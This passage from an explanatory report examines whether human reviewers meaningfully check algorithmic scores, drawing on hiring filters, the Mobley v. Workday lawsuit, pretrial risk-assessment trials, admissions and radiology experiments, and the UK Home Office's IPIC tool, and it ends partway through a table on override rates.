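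The ICO also expects developers to look again at how they design and market their tools. Its earlier work with developers found that many did not design fit scores to make decisions or market them for that purpose.

### Why nobody notices the lost applicants

Suppose the manager at the invented employer rejects all 500 red applications at a glance. The employer loses 25 of the 200 suitable applicants and will probably never find out, because a close reading of the green and amber bands still turns up the other 175. The vacancies fill, the new staff do well enough, and everyone concludes that the model works.

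Nobody can see the loss because rejected people produce no outcome data. An applicant wrongly marked green disappoints at interview, and the manager sees the mistake within weeks, but an applicant wrongly marked red has no interview, probation period or appraisal to compare with the score. Managers therefore complain only about weak candidates in the green band, the employer raises the cut-off, and a larger number of suitable people fall below it. If the employer later retrains the model on its own staff records, those also contain nobody from the red band.

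Some other fields have a partial substitute. The researchers in the Colorado trial could count hospital admissions even for children whose families no investigator had visited. Employers have nothing similar, because a rejected applicant who does well at a competitor doesn't appear in their files.

### Sampling below the cut-off

The employer can get some of the missing information by having someone read a sample of the red applications closely. The sample has to be random, because a manager picking by hand would probably take the applications nearest to amber. The person reading them should not know their colours, which is easy to arrange by hiding the colours and mixing in some green and amber applications.

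A small sample can be misleading. If 25 of the 500 red applicants are suitable and the employer draws 50 at random, the chance that the first is unsuitable is 475/500, the chance that the second is unsuitable too is 474/499, and so on. Multiplying all 50 fractions gives about 0.067, so about 7% of the time the sample would contain no suitable applicants, and the employer might decide that the red band was safe to ignore. By the usual 5% standard, finding no suitable applicants in a sample of 50 doesn't rule out the possibility that the band contains 27 of them.

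Larger samples do better, as the table shows for the same band. The last column is the standard error, roughly how far the employer's estimate of the number of suitable people in the band would typically be from the true figure of 25.

| Red applications read | Suitable ones found, on average | Chance of finding none | Typical error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.25 | 27% | 21 people |
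| 50 | 2.5 | 7% | 15 people |
| 100 | 5 | 0.3% | 10 people |
| 200 | 10 | Practically nil | 6 people |

The sample size needed depends on what the employer wants to know. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one suitable applicant, it has to read 56 red applications, and for a 99% chance it has to read 83. To estimate the number of suitable applicants to within ten with 95% confidence, it would have to read about 240, nearly half the band.

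The sample hardly needs to grow with the band, which gives large employers an advantage. Its required size depends mostly on how rare suitable people are. A rough rule for a 95% chance of finding at least one is to divide three by the smallest share of suitable people the employer wants to be able to detect. The employer would need to read 60 applications for a share of 5% and 300 for a share of 1%, whether the band contains 5,000 applications or 50,000. A small employer can pool several hiring rounds if the model and the cut-off stay the same.

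The mistakes may also mostly affect one group. If five of the 25 suitable applicants had career breaks that the model misread, a sample of 50 would miss all five 59% of the time. To find such a pattern, the employer needs a much larger sample or a separate one from that group.

At six minutes each, 100 readings take ten hours, a fifth of the time needed for the whole band. They show the employer roughly how many suitable applicants its cut-off rejects, and it can then move the cut-off or drop a question that works badly. But the reader can rescue only the suitable applicants who happen to be in the sample, five on average, and the 400 unread rejections are still solely automated. The readings also test the model only against a reader's opinion, which is weaker evidence than performance at work. To learn about performance, the employer would have to interview, and occasionally hire, a few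 people with low scores.

### The argument over filtering

Employers who filter can reasonably argue that they don't have time to read every application. At six minutes each, the company in the ICO's findings with around 10,000 applications would need 1,000 hours, or about half a year of one person's working time. According to Inside Privacy, the ICO acknowledges that automation can help employers process large volumes quickly and consistently.

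It also seems fairer to compare a filter with what a busy manager would otherwise do than with a close reading of every application. Suppose the invented employer has time for 500 close readings. If the manager picks 500 applications at random, about 100 suitable applicants go unread, compared with 25 if the manager reads the green and amber bands instead. An employer that gave up the model without adding reading time would therefore miss about 75 more suitable applicants.

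This comparison covers how many applicants are lost, but not whether different employers lose the same ones. Random choice spreads the losses, so someone whose application goes unread by one employer will probably have it read by another. If ten employers each read a random half of their applications, a suitable applicant who applied to all ten would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of going unread by all of them. If all ten used the same model and it marked that applicant red each time, all ten might pass them over. It is unclear how often different employers' tools make the same mistake about the same applicant.

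A plain rule set by a person is easier to defend than a prediction. If the law requires a lorry driver to have a licence, an applicant without one can't do the job, however good the rest of the application is. Applicants can know the rule in advance and can prove a mistake by producing the licence. A low fit score only gives odds, and the applicant has no document that would refute it. The ICO therefore treats kill questions differently from fit scores. The public seems to see a similar difference. According to Inside Privacy, the ICO reports that people see value in tools such as CV filtering but are warier of online behavioural assessments.

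A plain rule can still be a bad one. Requiring an unbroken employment history is as clear as requiring a licence, but it shuts out people who have been ill or have cared for a child. Software can also turn a plain rule into a prediction if it has to work out from a CV whether the applicant meets it. Jill Hughes, a plaintiff in a lawsuit against the software company Workday, says she was wrongly told in some rejections that she lacked a minimum requirement, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. It isn't clear what went wrong, but she could spot the error because the message gave a reason.

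### Mobley v. Workday

Lawsuits over hiring software are still rare. This may be because many applicants don't know that employers use it, according to experts cited in Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, a translated Reuters report. The report also links to news that a tutoring company settled the first bias case a US agency had brought over AI software. *Mobley v. Workday* is much broader, and is the first case to challenge the algorithms behind screening software in general.

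Derek Mobley, a Black American over 40 with disabilities, sued Workday in 2023. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that used Workday's screening tools, and got none of them. The suit relies on disparate impact, a doctrine in US discrimination law under which a practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately disadvantages a protected group, even unintentionally. Workday denies the claims, and the court has not yet decided whether they are true.

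Much of the argument about automated rejection relies on timing. Mobley says that some rejections arrived outside business hours and within an hour of his application. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Judge Rita Lin held in 2024 that the number and timing of the rejections, together with his allegations about biased training data, supported a "plausible inference" that the algorithms had rejected him automatically. That is a low standard of proof, suited to an early stage of a case. A kill question could produce an equally fast rejection, and an overnight email may deliver a decision that a manager made in the afternoon. De facto filtering might leave no timing evidence, because the manager clicks "reject" during office hours.

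Workday says that its tools don't make hiring decisions and that its customers keep full control. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) describes one of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, which compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday argued that the tool did not recommend or screen out anyone, and that customers could switch it off or ignore it. Lin rejected the argument at that stage. Mobley's theory is that the software participates in the decision, so it could cover not only automatic rejection but also cases where a "low" label led managers to leave an application unopened. In an earlier ruling, Lin had distinguished the alleged conduct from software that implements an employer's criteria "in a rote way".

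The 2025 order let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 and over about the age claim. More than 15,000 people have since joined, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). In June 2026 Lin allowed most of the additions to the suit under Californian law. She also refused to dismiss a claim that the software filters people out based on indirect signs such as gaps in employment history, which could affect applicants with disabilities or illnesses. In July she refused Workday an immediate appeal over whether job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

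In September the plaintiffs asked for class status on race, sex, age and disability, according to Hoff (2026) in *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*. The class could include millions of applicants. According to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast from the law firm Duane Morris, the motion includes calculations by the plaintiffs' experts that rejections of Black applicants differed from the expected number by more than 18 standard deviations, and rejections of women by more than 15. If the calculations are right, chance is a very unlikely explanation, but these figures don't give the size of the gap in rejection rates. With a million applications from each of two groups and rejection rates near 90%, a gap of less than one percentage point would amount to 18 standard deviations.

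In its reply on 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to refuse class status and break up the group of 15,000, arguing that each customer configures the software differently and makes its own decisions. It also argued that nobody had shown that its tools evaluated most of the applications, and said that most customers had never used the skills-matching tool. If so, scores may have played no part in many of the rejections. Individual employers' records could help settle this if they show which tools were switched on and whether anyone opened an application before rejecting it. Lin has scheduled a hearing on class status for March 2027.

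## Whether a reviewer can ignore a score

Workday told the court that its customers could ignore the labels its software put on applicants. Such a claim can mean that the reviewer never sees the score, sees it but gives it no weight, or is allowed not to use the tool. Evidence for one of these often doesn't support the others.

Withholding the score is the most reliable way to keep it out of a decision, because reviewers can't weigh a number they haven't seen. But the organisation, not the reviewer, decides whether to withhold it, and withholding fails if something else reveals the score. A reviewer who works down a list sorted by score knows roughly how each person scored, even if the screen hides the number.

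Logs cannot record whether a reviewer who saw a score gave it any weight, and the reviewer may not know either. A reviewer who agrees with the score may have reached the same view independently, and one who disagrees may still have moved partway towards it.

Permission to leave a tool unused is much easier to write into a policy and to check than a requirement to disregard a score already seen. The Colorado child protection teams had that permission but still consulted the score most of the time. The AI Act's wording on disregarding a system's output also concerns what the overseer is able and allowed to do. None of this shows that a person who has looked at a score can then decide as if they hadn't.

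### Anchoring

Anchoring is the main reason to doubt that a reviewer can ignore a score. People tend to start from a number they have seen and adjust their estimate from there, usually not far enough. Suppose a hiring manager sees a score of 35 beside an applicant's name, decides to disregard it, and reads the application. The manager may now see a two-year employment gap as a warning, when it might have seemed a minor detail if the score had been 85. The manager can't remove the score's influence afterwards, because it has already affected how they read the application.

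Researchers measure how much advice influences someone by asking for an estimate before and after the advice and calculating what fraction of the distance to the advice the person moved. If a pathologist first estimates 20%, the software gives 40% and the final answer is 30%, the advice had a weight of 0.5. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathologists, the average weight was 0.51, and the influence was stronger under time pressure. On average, then, the pathologists were far from ignoring the advice. Moving halfway isn't necessarily a mistake, since the average of two decent estimates is often better than either.

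The order in which people see information also matters. *First Impressions* (2026) reports an experiment in which people rated products after reading an AI summary and other customers' reviews. The summary moved their ratings more when it came first, but the customer reviews had about the same influence in either position. These were shoppers with little at stake, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a benefits office.

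Anchoring matters because a second judgement is most useful when it is independent of the first. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (2023) analyses this mathematically for an algorithm that ranks items and shows some of them to a person, who picks one. If the person takes the algorithm's ranking as the truth, the two together are always less accurate than the algorithm alone, however good the person's own judgement would have been. This is because the person still makes mistakes but no longer adds any knowledge of their own. Complete anchoring is an extreme assumption, and milder anchoring does less damage.

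### The admissions experiment

A field experiment at a selective US university is more reassuring about experienced reviewers. After the university made standardised tests optional and applications rose, it introduced a score to help admissions officers decide where to direct their attention. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, studied how the score affected 19,545 applications in the 2022 regular admissions round.

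The researchers could not ethically give some applicants a score they knew to be worse, so they built two models with the same method and the same kinds of data. They trained one on a single earlier year of applications and the other on two. In a test on past applications, the models were almost equally accurate overall, scoring a randomly chosen admitted applicant above a randomly chosen rejected one about 87% and 88% of the time. Each model's predictions became a score from 1 to 10, with a tenth of applicants at each level, and the two models gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants. The officers saw one model's score for each application, chosen at random, and didn't know which model had produced it.

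Lee and colleagues call the quantity they wanted to measure algorithmic sensitivity. It is the average change in the chance of a favourable decision when the reviewer sees the more favourable of two scores for the same person instead of the less favourable one. In symbols, it is

AS = E[Y(H) − Y(L)],

where Y(H) is 1 if the applicant would get in with the higher score on display and 0 if not, Y(L) is the same for the lower score, and E is the average over applicants. If 40% would get in with the higher score and 30% with the lower, the sensitivity is 0.10, or ten percentage points. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one applicant, but random assignment makes the two groups comparable. The measure also needs no correct answer to compare decisions with, which suits admissions, where there often isn't one.

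The table gives the results for the 14,305 applications on which the models disagreed. The 95% intervals follow from the published standard errors.

| Which model gave the higher score | Applications | Admitted with higher score shown | Admitted with lower score shown | Sensitivity, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 7,166 | 4.48% | 4.20% | +0.29 (−0.65 to +1.23) |
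| Model 2 | 7,139 | 4.27% | 3.71% | +0.56 (−0.34 to +1.46) |
| Either | 14,305 | 4.38% | 3.96% | +0.42 (−0.23 to +1.07) |

All three intervals include zero, so the experiment found no clear effect. It is still evidence against strong anchoring, because officers who moved towards whatever number they saw would have admitted noticeably more of the applicants with the higher score. But the pooled interval just allows a rise of one percentage point, which would increase an applicant's chances by about a quarter, since only about 4% get in.

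The results by size of disagreement are harder to interpret. If officers relied on the score, larger gaps between the models' scores should affect their decisions more, but Lee and colleagues found no consistent pattern of this kind. However, their breakdown appears to contain a sign error in the rows where Model 1 gave the higher score. For example, at a gap of three levels, 5.3% of applicants were admitted when officers saw the higher score and 1.6% when they saw the lower one, yet the effect is listed as negative.

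In a recalculation from the printed admission rates, the higher score raised admissions by about 1.1 points where the gap was two levels or more, with an interval of roughly 0.3 to 1.9. Nobody planned that comparison in advance, and at a gap of five levels the effect was strongly negative. This finding is a reason to look at the data again, but it is too weak to overturn the main result.

Even a true zero would not mean that the officers ignored the scores. Every application came with a score, and the two models' scores were fairly similar (correlation 0.75). An officer who treated anything above 7 as promising would have reacted the same way to an 8 from one model and a 9 from the other. Lee and colleagues accept that officers may have given the score little weight, or considerable weight while discounting small differences. Their design can't distinguish between these. Admission rates did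 rise steadily with the displayed score, but the models were built to predict admission, so this would have happened even if officers had ignored the scores.

The university also never used the scores as cut-offs, and officers had essays, recommendation letters and their own experience to draw on. We can therefore learn little from the result about a manager who opens only the green applications, because that manager never reads the others and so can't correct their scores.

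### The Public Safety Assessment trial

An experiment can measure the effect of seeing a score only if reviewers decide some cases without seeing one. Researchers have run such trials of the Public Safety Assessment, a score that many US courts use shortly after an arrest. It uses a person's age and eight or nine facts about their criminal history to rate two risks, each from 1 to 6: that they will miss a court date and that they will commit a new crime. It also flags a raised risk of violence. A second formula turns the ratings into a recommendation on bail.

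*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which assigned cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A court employee numbered the cases in order of arrival, and the judge received a printout with the scores, the facts behind them and the recommendation only for even-numbered cases. The judge could accept, modify or ignore the recommendation. The judge mainly chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires the person only to sign a promise to return.

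In the first 1,891 cases, the judge gave signature bonds at almost the same rate without the score (705 of 943 people) as with it (705 of 948). Similar rates can hide changes in who gets which decision. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used a slightly updated version of the data to compare each decision with the recommendation, even when the judge hadn't seen it.

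| Recommendation and decision | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Both cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Recommendation cash bail, decision signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Recommendation signature bond, decision cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Share of decisions against the recommendation | 30.1% | 24.5% |

When the judge could see the score, decisions were more lenient for people with favourable scores and harsher for the others, and the two changes cancelled out overall. The judge's agreement with the formula rose by 5.6 percentage points, with an interval of about 1.7 to 9.5, but the decisions did not become more accurate.

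The column without the score is valuable because few organisations have a comparison like it. The judge's decisions matched about 70% of the recommendations even when the judge hadn't seen them, so most of the 75.5% agreement in the other group can be explained without any influence from the score. The same comparison can't be made for the high agreement rate among Spanish police officers using VioGén, because nobody knows how often they would have reached the same answer unaided.

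The final results confirm that the score had some influence on decisions. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found modest but statistically significant shifts towards the recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% received signature bonds when the score was available and 58% when it was not. Rates of new crime and missed court dates did not change.

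The trial is an imperfect test of whether a judge can ignore a score. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) points out that one judge handled all the cases in the original analysis, so the 5.6 points may partly reflect that person's habits. The judge also alternated between cases with and without a printout, and may have learned from the printouts what the formula would produce in the other cases, which would make the measured effect too small. The prosecutor and the defence lawyer could see the score as well, so their arguments may have conveyed it even if the judge put the printout aside.

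A second trial covered 9,855 cases in four Utah counties, where judges decided from paper files without a hearing. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that these judges were much harsher than the recommendations. They set cash bail against a recommendation of release in 52.7% of all cases when they couldn't see the score, and in 46.1% when they could. Including the cases where they were more lenient, the judges went against the recommendation about 58% of the time without the score and 52% with it. Agreement without the score was very different in the Wisconsin and Utah courts, but seeing the score raised it by about six points in both.

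These figures fit the wider research on courts. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* reports that most US courts with pretrial scores offer them only as advice and that judges frequently ignore the recommendations. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that risk scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. But "ignore" in this literature usually means deciding against a recommendation. The Utah judges did that in about half of the cases where they saw the score, and the score still influenced them. A high rate of disagreement shows that reviewers feel free to depart from a score, but it is much weaker evidence that they can put the score out of their minds.

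### Recording a judgement before the score appears

If people can't reliably disregard a number they have seen, the organisation can ask for their judgement first. The reviewer reads the case, records a provisional decision, and only then sees the score and may revise the decision. The Colorado teams usually heard the allegation before they saw the score, but they had not yet committed to an answer. Judging by *First Impressions*, hearing the evidence first probably weakens the score's influence, but it leaves no record of what the team would have decided without the score.

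Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested the full procedure on 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings, with help from a model that flagged a finding if its confidence was at least 60%. Eleven radiologists saw the model's output from the start, and eight saw it only after recording their own diagnoses.

Radiologists who saw the output at once agreed with it on 91% of findings, compared with 89% for those who saw it later. The difference was larger for findings the model flagged, of which the first group reported 71% and the second 65%. It was clearest at the 60% threshold, where a tiny rise in the model's confidence makes a red triangle appear. Crossing the threshold raised the chance that a radiologist reported the finding by 24 percentage points when the triangle was visible from the start, and by 11 when it appeared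 later. The order made little difference for findings that the radiologists considered critical to the animal's health.

Recording a judgement first helped radiologists avoid some of the model's errors but also led them to reject some of its correct advice. On the findings where radiologists normally agree with each other, those who judged first were right 66% of the time when the model was wrong, compared with 62% for the other group. When the model was right, they scored 94% and the others 96%. Overall accuracy was 90% for those who judged first and 91% for those who didn't, a difference too small to detect in a study of this size. The model alone reached 94%, so the radiologists would have done better by relying on it somewhat more.

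Radiologists who had already recorded a diagnosis changed only 70 of 10,560 answers after seeing the model's output, or about 5% of those where they and the model disagreed. The procedure came close to ignoring the model, whether or not its output was worth using. People may defend an answer once they have committed to it, and reopening a finished case takes effort. These radiologists also rated the model as less useful. They were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the model, which is a loss because a disagreement is a good reason to take another look.

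Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, although Fogliato and colleagues had expected the procedure to take longer. Individual speeds varied too much for a firm conclusion.

Other studies disagree about the benefits. Fogliato and colleagues cite earlier experiments with members of the public. Green and Chen found that recording a first prediction improved accuracy slightly, Buçinca and colleagues found that it reduced reliance on wrong advice, and a study by Fogliato and others detected no difference. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) also treats the effect of the order as unsettled.

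*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a study of people who mark brief awakenings in sleep recordings, also supports having reviewers judge first. Participants' counts improved much more when they used the model afterwards, as a quality check, than when they had it from the start, and systematic under-counting was about 24 percentage points lower. Many still preferred to have the model from the start because it made them feel faster and more confident. An organisation that asks its reviewers which order they prefer may therefore choose the less accurate one.

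The organisation can also stop asking the reviewer to weigh the score. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the model's advice and then decides, with one in which the person and the model judge independently and a fixed procedure combines their answers. In a comparison based on more than 50,000 human choices, the independent procedure was more accurate than giving people advice with explanations, except when people's own judgements were no better than chance. People were poor at telling good advice from bad and, on the whole, used advice too little. An employer could send an application to a second manager only when the first manager and the model disagree. The first manager would then judge without seeing the score, but would no longer have the final word on every case.

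Whatever happens after a disagreement, a recorded first judgement lets the organisation count how often reviewers change their minds, and in which direction. The count is reliable only if the first judgement is. If the form comes with "no" already selected, as it did for the radiologists, a tired reviewer can leave it and wait for the score. If reviewers can edit their first answer after seeing the score, the record may show initial agreement where there was none.

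Judging applications before seeing their scores is also hard to combine with the reason many organisations buy a scoring tool, which is to avoid reading everything. A manager can't judge an application first if its score decides whether the manager opens it. At the invented employer, judging every application first would take 100 hours. The manager could instead read only the 500 green and amber applications, shuffled and with their colours hidden until the manager has recorded a decision on each. That would take half the time and protect the manager's judgement of those 500, but the applications from suitable people in the red band would still go unread.

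## What it takes to override a score

Overriding a score is easier to observe than ignoring one, because anyone with the records can compare the decision with the recommendation. A hiring manager who invites an applicant the model rated red to an interview has overridden the score, however much the rating influenced them.

Permission to disagree is only part of what a reviewer needs. An override requires all of the following:

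- Authority to decide against the score, either alone or with someone's approval.
- An alternative to choose. Saying no to a recommendation achieves little if nobody knows what should happen to the case instead.
- Information that could justify a different decision, usually a fact that the model never received or got wrong.
- A working control in the software, which records the different decision and passes it on to the systems that other staff use.
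- Effect before the decision applies to the person.

Reviewers can easily overlook options that a tool doesn't offer. In November 2022 the UK Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, began using its Electronic Monitoring Review Tool in regular reviews of people on immigration bail who wear a GPS tag. The tool could output red, to keep the ankle tag, or green, to switch to a handheld tracker with a fingerprint scanner. It could not recommend ending the tracking, according to *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), a complaint by Privacy International, a London organisation that campaigns on technology and rights. A caseworker would have had to think of removing the device altogether without any prompt from the tool.

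On the form behind the tool, a caseworker could record that a person had no relevant vulnerability without involving anyone senior, but to record one serious enough to justify a change of device, the caseworker had to confirm that a senior official had made the request. Recording a vulnerability wasn't strictly an override, because it happened before the tool produced its recommendation, but a reviewer who supplies the facts can influence the result at that stage too.

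The Home Office says it dropped the tool in August 2023 for lack of evidence that it made reviews more efficient. Privacy International disputes this, citing a May 2024 letter that mentions a support tool. The published extract omits the date of the review in which caseworkers used it, so the letter doesn't establish whether they used it after August 2023.

### When agreeing takes less effort

A reviewer may have everything on the list and still rarely override a score, because agreeing is easier. If the score sets a default outcome, the reviewer can agree by doing nothing. In the Polish employment services, an adviser who checked a jobseeker's category and agreed with it produced the same result as one who never checked. A default can also look like the organisation's advice, which can make reviewers feel they have to justify changing it.

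Other systems make the reviewer click either way but ask for more work when the reviewer disagrees. Suppose a caseworker thinks that correcting a wrong recommendation is worth ten minutes of effort, and that rejecting a right one does an equal amount of damage. If both answers take the same time, the caseworker will reject any recommendation that is more likely to be wrong than right. Now suppose that rejecting takes two minutes longer. If p is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, rejecting is worth the trouble only if

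10p − 10(1 − p) > 2,

which means that p has to be above 60%. If rejecting takes four minutes longer, p has to be above 70%. The caseworker has the same authority as before, but now accepts some recommendations that they believe are probably wrong.

These numbers are invented, and few people weigh their cases so explicitly. A short form won't stop a reviewer who is certain that a recommendation is wrong, but it has more influence on one who is unsure, as reviewers who haven't read the file closely often should be. The form also gives reviewers a reason not to read the file, since finding a problem means more work for them.

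Overriding a recommendation can take much more effort than just filling in the form. A caseworker can accept a recommendation without opening the file, but can't easily write a sensible reason for rejecting one without reading it. If the reading takes ten minutes and the form takes two, a careful rejection takes twelve minutes longer than a careless acceptance.

### The Home Office's IPIC tool

Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) is a Home Office tool that recommends which people immigration enforcement staff should consider next, and for what action. The Home Office piloted it in 2016 and has extended it since 2019. Staff use it, for example, to prepare removals from the UK and to refer cases to other public bodies, such as the health service, which may then charge the person for treatment. Each use has its own conditions for including or excluding people, called "business rules".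 The tool's data include nationality, criminal record, past detention and markers of poor health.

The Home Office released redacted training manuals in October 2024, during a dispute over a freedom of information request by Privacy International. One of them, *Identify & Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC)* (2023), is for staff with manager access who work on removals. A manager filters the recommendations, for instance by age, nationality or region, and assigns them to a group of caseworkers. A caseworker then opens a recommendation, reads the tabs of information about the person, and must check the Home Office's other case systems before making a decision.

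To accept the recommendation, the caseworker clicks "Accept" and then "Submit", which confirms that they have recorded any updates in the main case system. To reject it, the caseworker clicks "Reject", ticks at least one reason from a list, writes an explanation and clicks "Confirm". They should also update other systems where necessary, so that IPIC doesn't recommend the same person again.

The caseworker can instead put a case on hold, but this also requires a reason and an explanation, and the Home Office forbids using holds routinely. Of the three choices, only accepting requires no explanation. Staff can still change a decision while the case remains on its tab, which is five days for an accepted case and 20 for a rejected one.

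The manuals for other uses differ mainly in how much they require the caseworker to do before a decision. The table draws on the comparison by Privacy International, which obtained manuals for six uses.

| Use of IPIC | Checks required before deciding | What rejection requires |
|---|---|---|
| Removals | IPIC's own data and the other case systems | A listed reason, with a box for written detail |
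| Failed applications to the EU Settlement Scheme | No explicit instruction for the first decision | A listed reason or an optional written one |
| Reporting to the Home Office digitally | That personal details are correct and the recommendation is appropriate | A listed reason |
| Action at reporting centres | No explicit instruction | A reason |
| Tracing people who have absconded | IPIC's own data and the other case systems | A reason |
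| Referral to other public bodies | IPIC's own data and the other case systems, using separate guidance notes | A listed reason, or a written one if none fits |

None of the six requires a reason for accepting. The written detail is less of a burden in some uses than in others. The January 2023 manual for removals lists it as a separate step, while Privacy International describes the box for it as optional. If it is optional, rejecting takes perhaps one more tick than accepting, a small difference for someone who has already read the file.

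For referrals, a manager checks a sample of both accepted and rejected cases before approving the caseworkers' decisions. Managers must also tell the team responsible for the rules if caseworkers have rejected "too many" cases, though it is unclear how many that is. This instruction is reasonable, since a sudden rise in rejections could mean that a rule is faulty. But managers should also report a sudden rise in acceptances, because caseworkers could have stopped checking.

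Privacy International calls features like these "design nudges" and argues that they encourage staff to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. The Home Office, however, told the ICO that IPIC is not a trained model and does not make decisions, according to the regulator's *Decision notice* (2024) on the information request. It said that the tool saves staff time searching for the next case, and that a person reviews every recommendation where a decision would affect a migrant. It also says it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them.

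Accepting a recommendation doesn't by itself start the action, because staff still have to enter it in the main case system. The manual for digital reporting supports the Home Office on this point, since a caseworker who accepts a recommendation there must then set the person up separately. That extra step gives someone another chance to notice a mistake, but it also makes accepting more work. The difference in effort between accepting and overriding may therefore be smaller than it looks from the buttons, depending on how much work the action involves.

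The ICO accepted the Home Office's explanation, including its claim that IPIC involves no profiling. But the ICO was deciding which documents the Home Office could withhold, and did not examine whether the human review was meaningful under data protection law. Privacy International adds that the Home Office had accepted in its data protection assessment that IPIC does involve profiling.

The two accounts are compatible on most other points, because the Home Office describes what caseworkers have the power to do and Privacy International describes what the software makes easy. On paper, an IPIC caseworker has authority, somewhere else to send the case, access to the underlying files, a reject button and time to act. The manuals also show that caseworkers have to explain a decision only when they reject a recommendation. They don't show how long caseworkers spend on a file or how often they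 reject a recommendation. The Home Office could work out how often they do, because IPIC produces reports that count accepted, rejected and held cases and identify who decided each one. The example report in the January 2023 manual contains only dummy data.

IPIC caseworkers can also override the rules only by declining to act against someone the rules have selected. They can't add people the rules have left out, because those people don't appear in the queue. For most enforcement action, this is the protection the person concerned would want. That is less clear for the tracing team, whose priorities include missing children and vulnerable adults as well as people the Home Office wants to remove.

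### Whether to demand reasons

The Home Office has a good argument for asking caseworkers why they reject a recommendation, because the answers help it find faults in the rules or the data. If 40 caseworkers reject recommendations because the person has a pending claim that IPIC failed to register, someone can fix the data feed, and the next 400 people in that position won't reach the queue. Having to explain a rejection may also restrain reviewers who would otherwise make exceptions for people they like.

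The argument against requiring reasons only for rejections is that it makes rejecting a recommendation more work than accepting it. It also leaves unexplained the decisions that people have most reason to contest. Someone whose removal goes ahead may badly need to know why the caseworker agreed with the recommendation, but the record shows only that the caseworker clicked to accept it.

The evidence about the rules is also lopsided, because reasons for rejection describe only the errors that caseworkers noticed. If the rules regularly select people with a certain medical condition and caseworkers regularly miss it, there will be no rejections to analyse, and the rules will look fine.

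An organisation could ask reviewers to give reasons for accepting a recommendation as well as for rejecting one, which would remove the difference in effort. The extra time this takes depends on how often reviewers agree with the recommendations. Suppose caseworkers handle 1,000 recommendations, reject 50, and need two minutes to write each explanation. Explaining only the rejections takes 100 minutes, while explaining every decision takes over 33 hours. After a week or so, caseworkers would probably be pasting the same sentence into many of the 950 explanations for accepting.

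Random sampling takes less time. The software could select one case in ten before the caseworker decides, and ask for a written reason whatever the decision is. Because the request comes either way, it adds no more work to rejecting than to accepting, and it takes about 200 minutes for the 1,000 cases. But the organisation would get written reasons for only about five of the 50 rejections, and would lose most of the information it wanted about faulty rules.

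A reasonable compromise is to require one tick for every decision and a written reason for the random sample. The ticks for accepting should refer to facts the caseworker has checked, such as a valid travel document or no pending claim, because a box marked "I agree" would record nothing more than the click on "accept". The organisation would then have a basic reason for each of the 50 rejections and a fact it could check for each of the 950 acceptances.

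Some organisations deliberately make it harder to override a score in one direction, because they think one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, for example, when the score is very high, a supervisor must approve a decision not to investigate a child's case. Unequal effort can be defensible if the organisation has chosen it openly and can say which error it is trying to prevent, but it is harder to defend when it results from the layout of a form.

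### Published override rates

Few organisations publish their override rate, the share of reviewed cases in which the reviewer decides against the score. Three fairly well-known rates, from Spain, Catalonia and Poland, are all very low, but the reviewers' powers differed between the three.

Spanish police use VioGén after someone reports violence by a partner or former partner. An officer answers questions about the case, and the software calculates a risk level that determines how much protection the police provide. At the time of the external audit that found 95% agreement, officers could raise the level but not lower it. So in the remaining 5% or so of cases, an officer thought the victim was in more danger than the software had calculated. Cases in which an officer thought the level was too high count as agreement.

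Prisons in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate, among other things, the risk that a prisoner will commit another violent offence. The estimate can influence decisions about leave and parole. Staff can raise or lower the calculated level, but the Spanish newspaper La Vanguardia reported in 2021 that they had done so in only about 3% of assessments.

The rate was even lower in Poland, where employment service advisers moved a jobseeker to a different category in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights organisation.

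These figures can't be used to rank the three groups of reviewers by independence, because the Spanish rate counts changes in only one direction and the Polish rate includes cases that the adviser may never have considered.

### Why a low rate is ambiguous

Even within one system, an override rate combines three quantities that have little to do with each other. One is the share of the model's outputs that are wrong, written here as e. Another is the catch rate, c, which is the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides. The last is the false-override rate, f, which is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer overrides by mistake. The override rate is then

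r = e × c + (1 − e) × f.

An organisation that knows only r has one equation with three unknowns. The table shows three invented offices that each review 1,000 cases with two possible answers and report an override rate of 5%.

| Office | Wrong outputs from the model | Wrong outputs overridden | Correct outputs overridden | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
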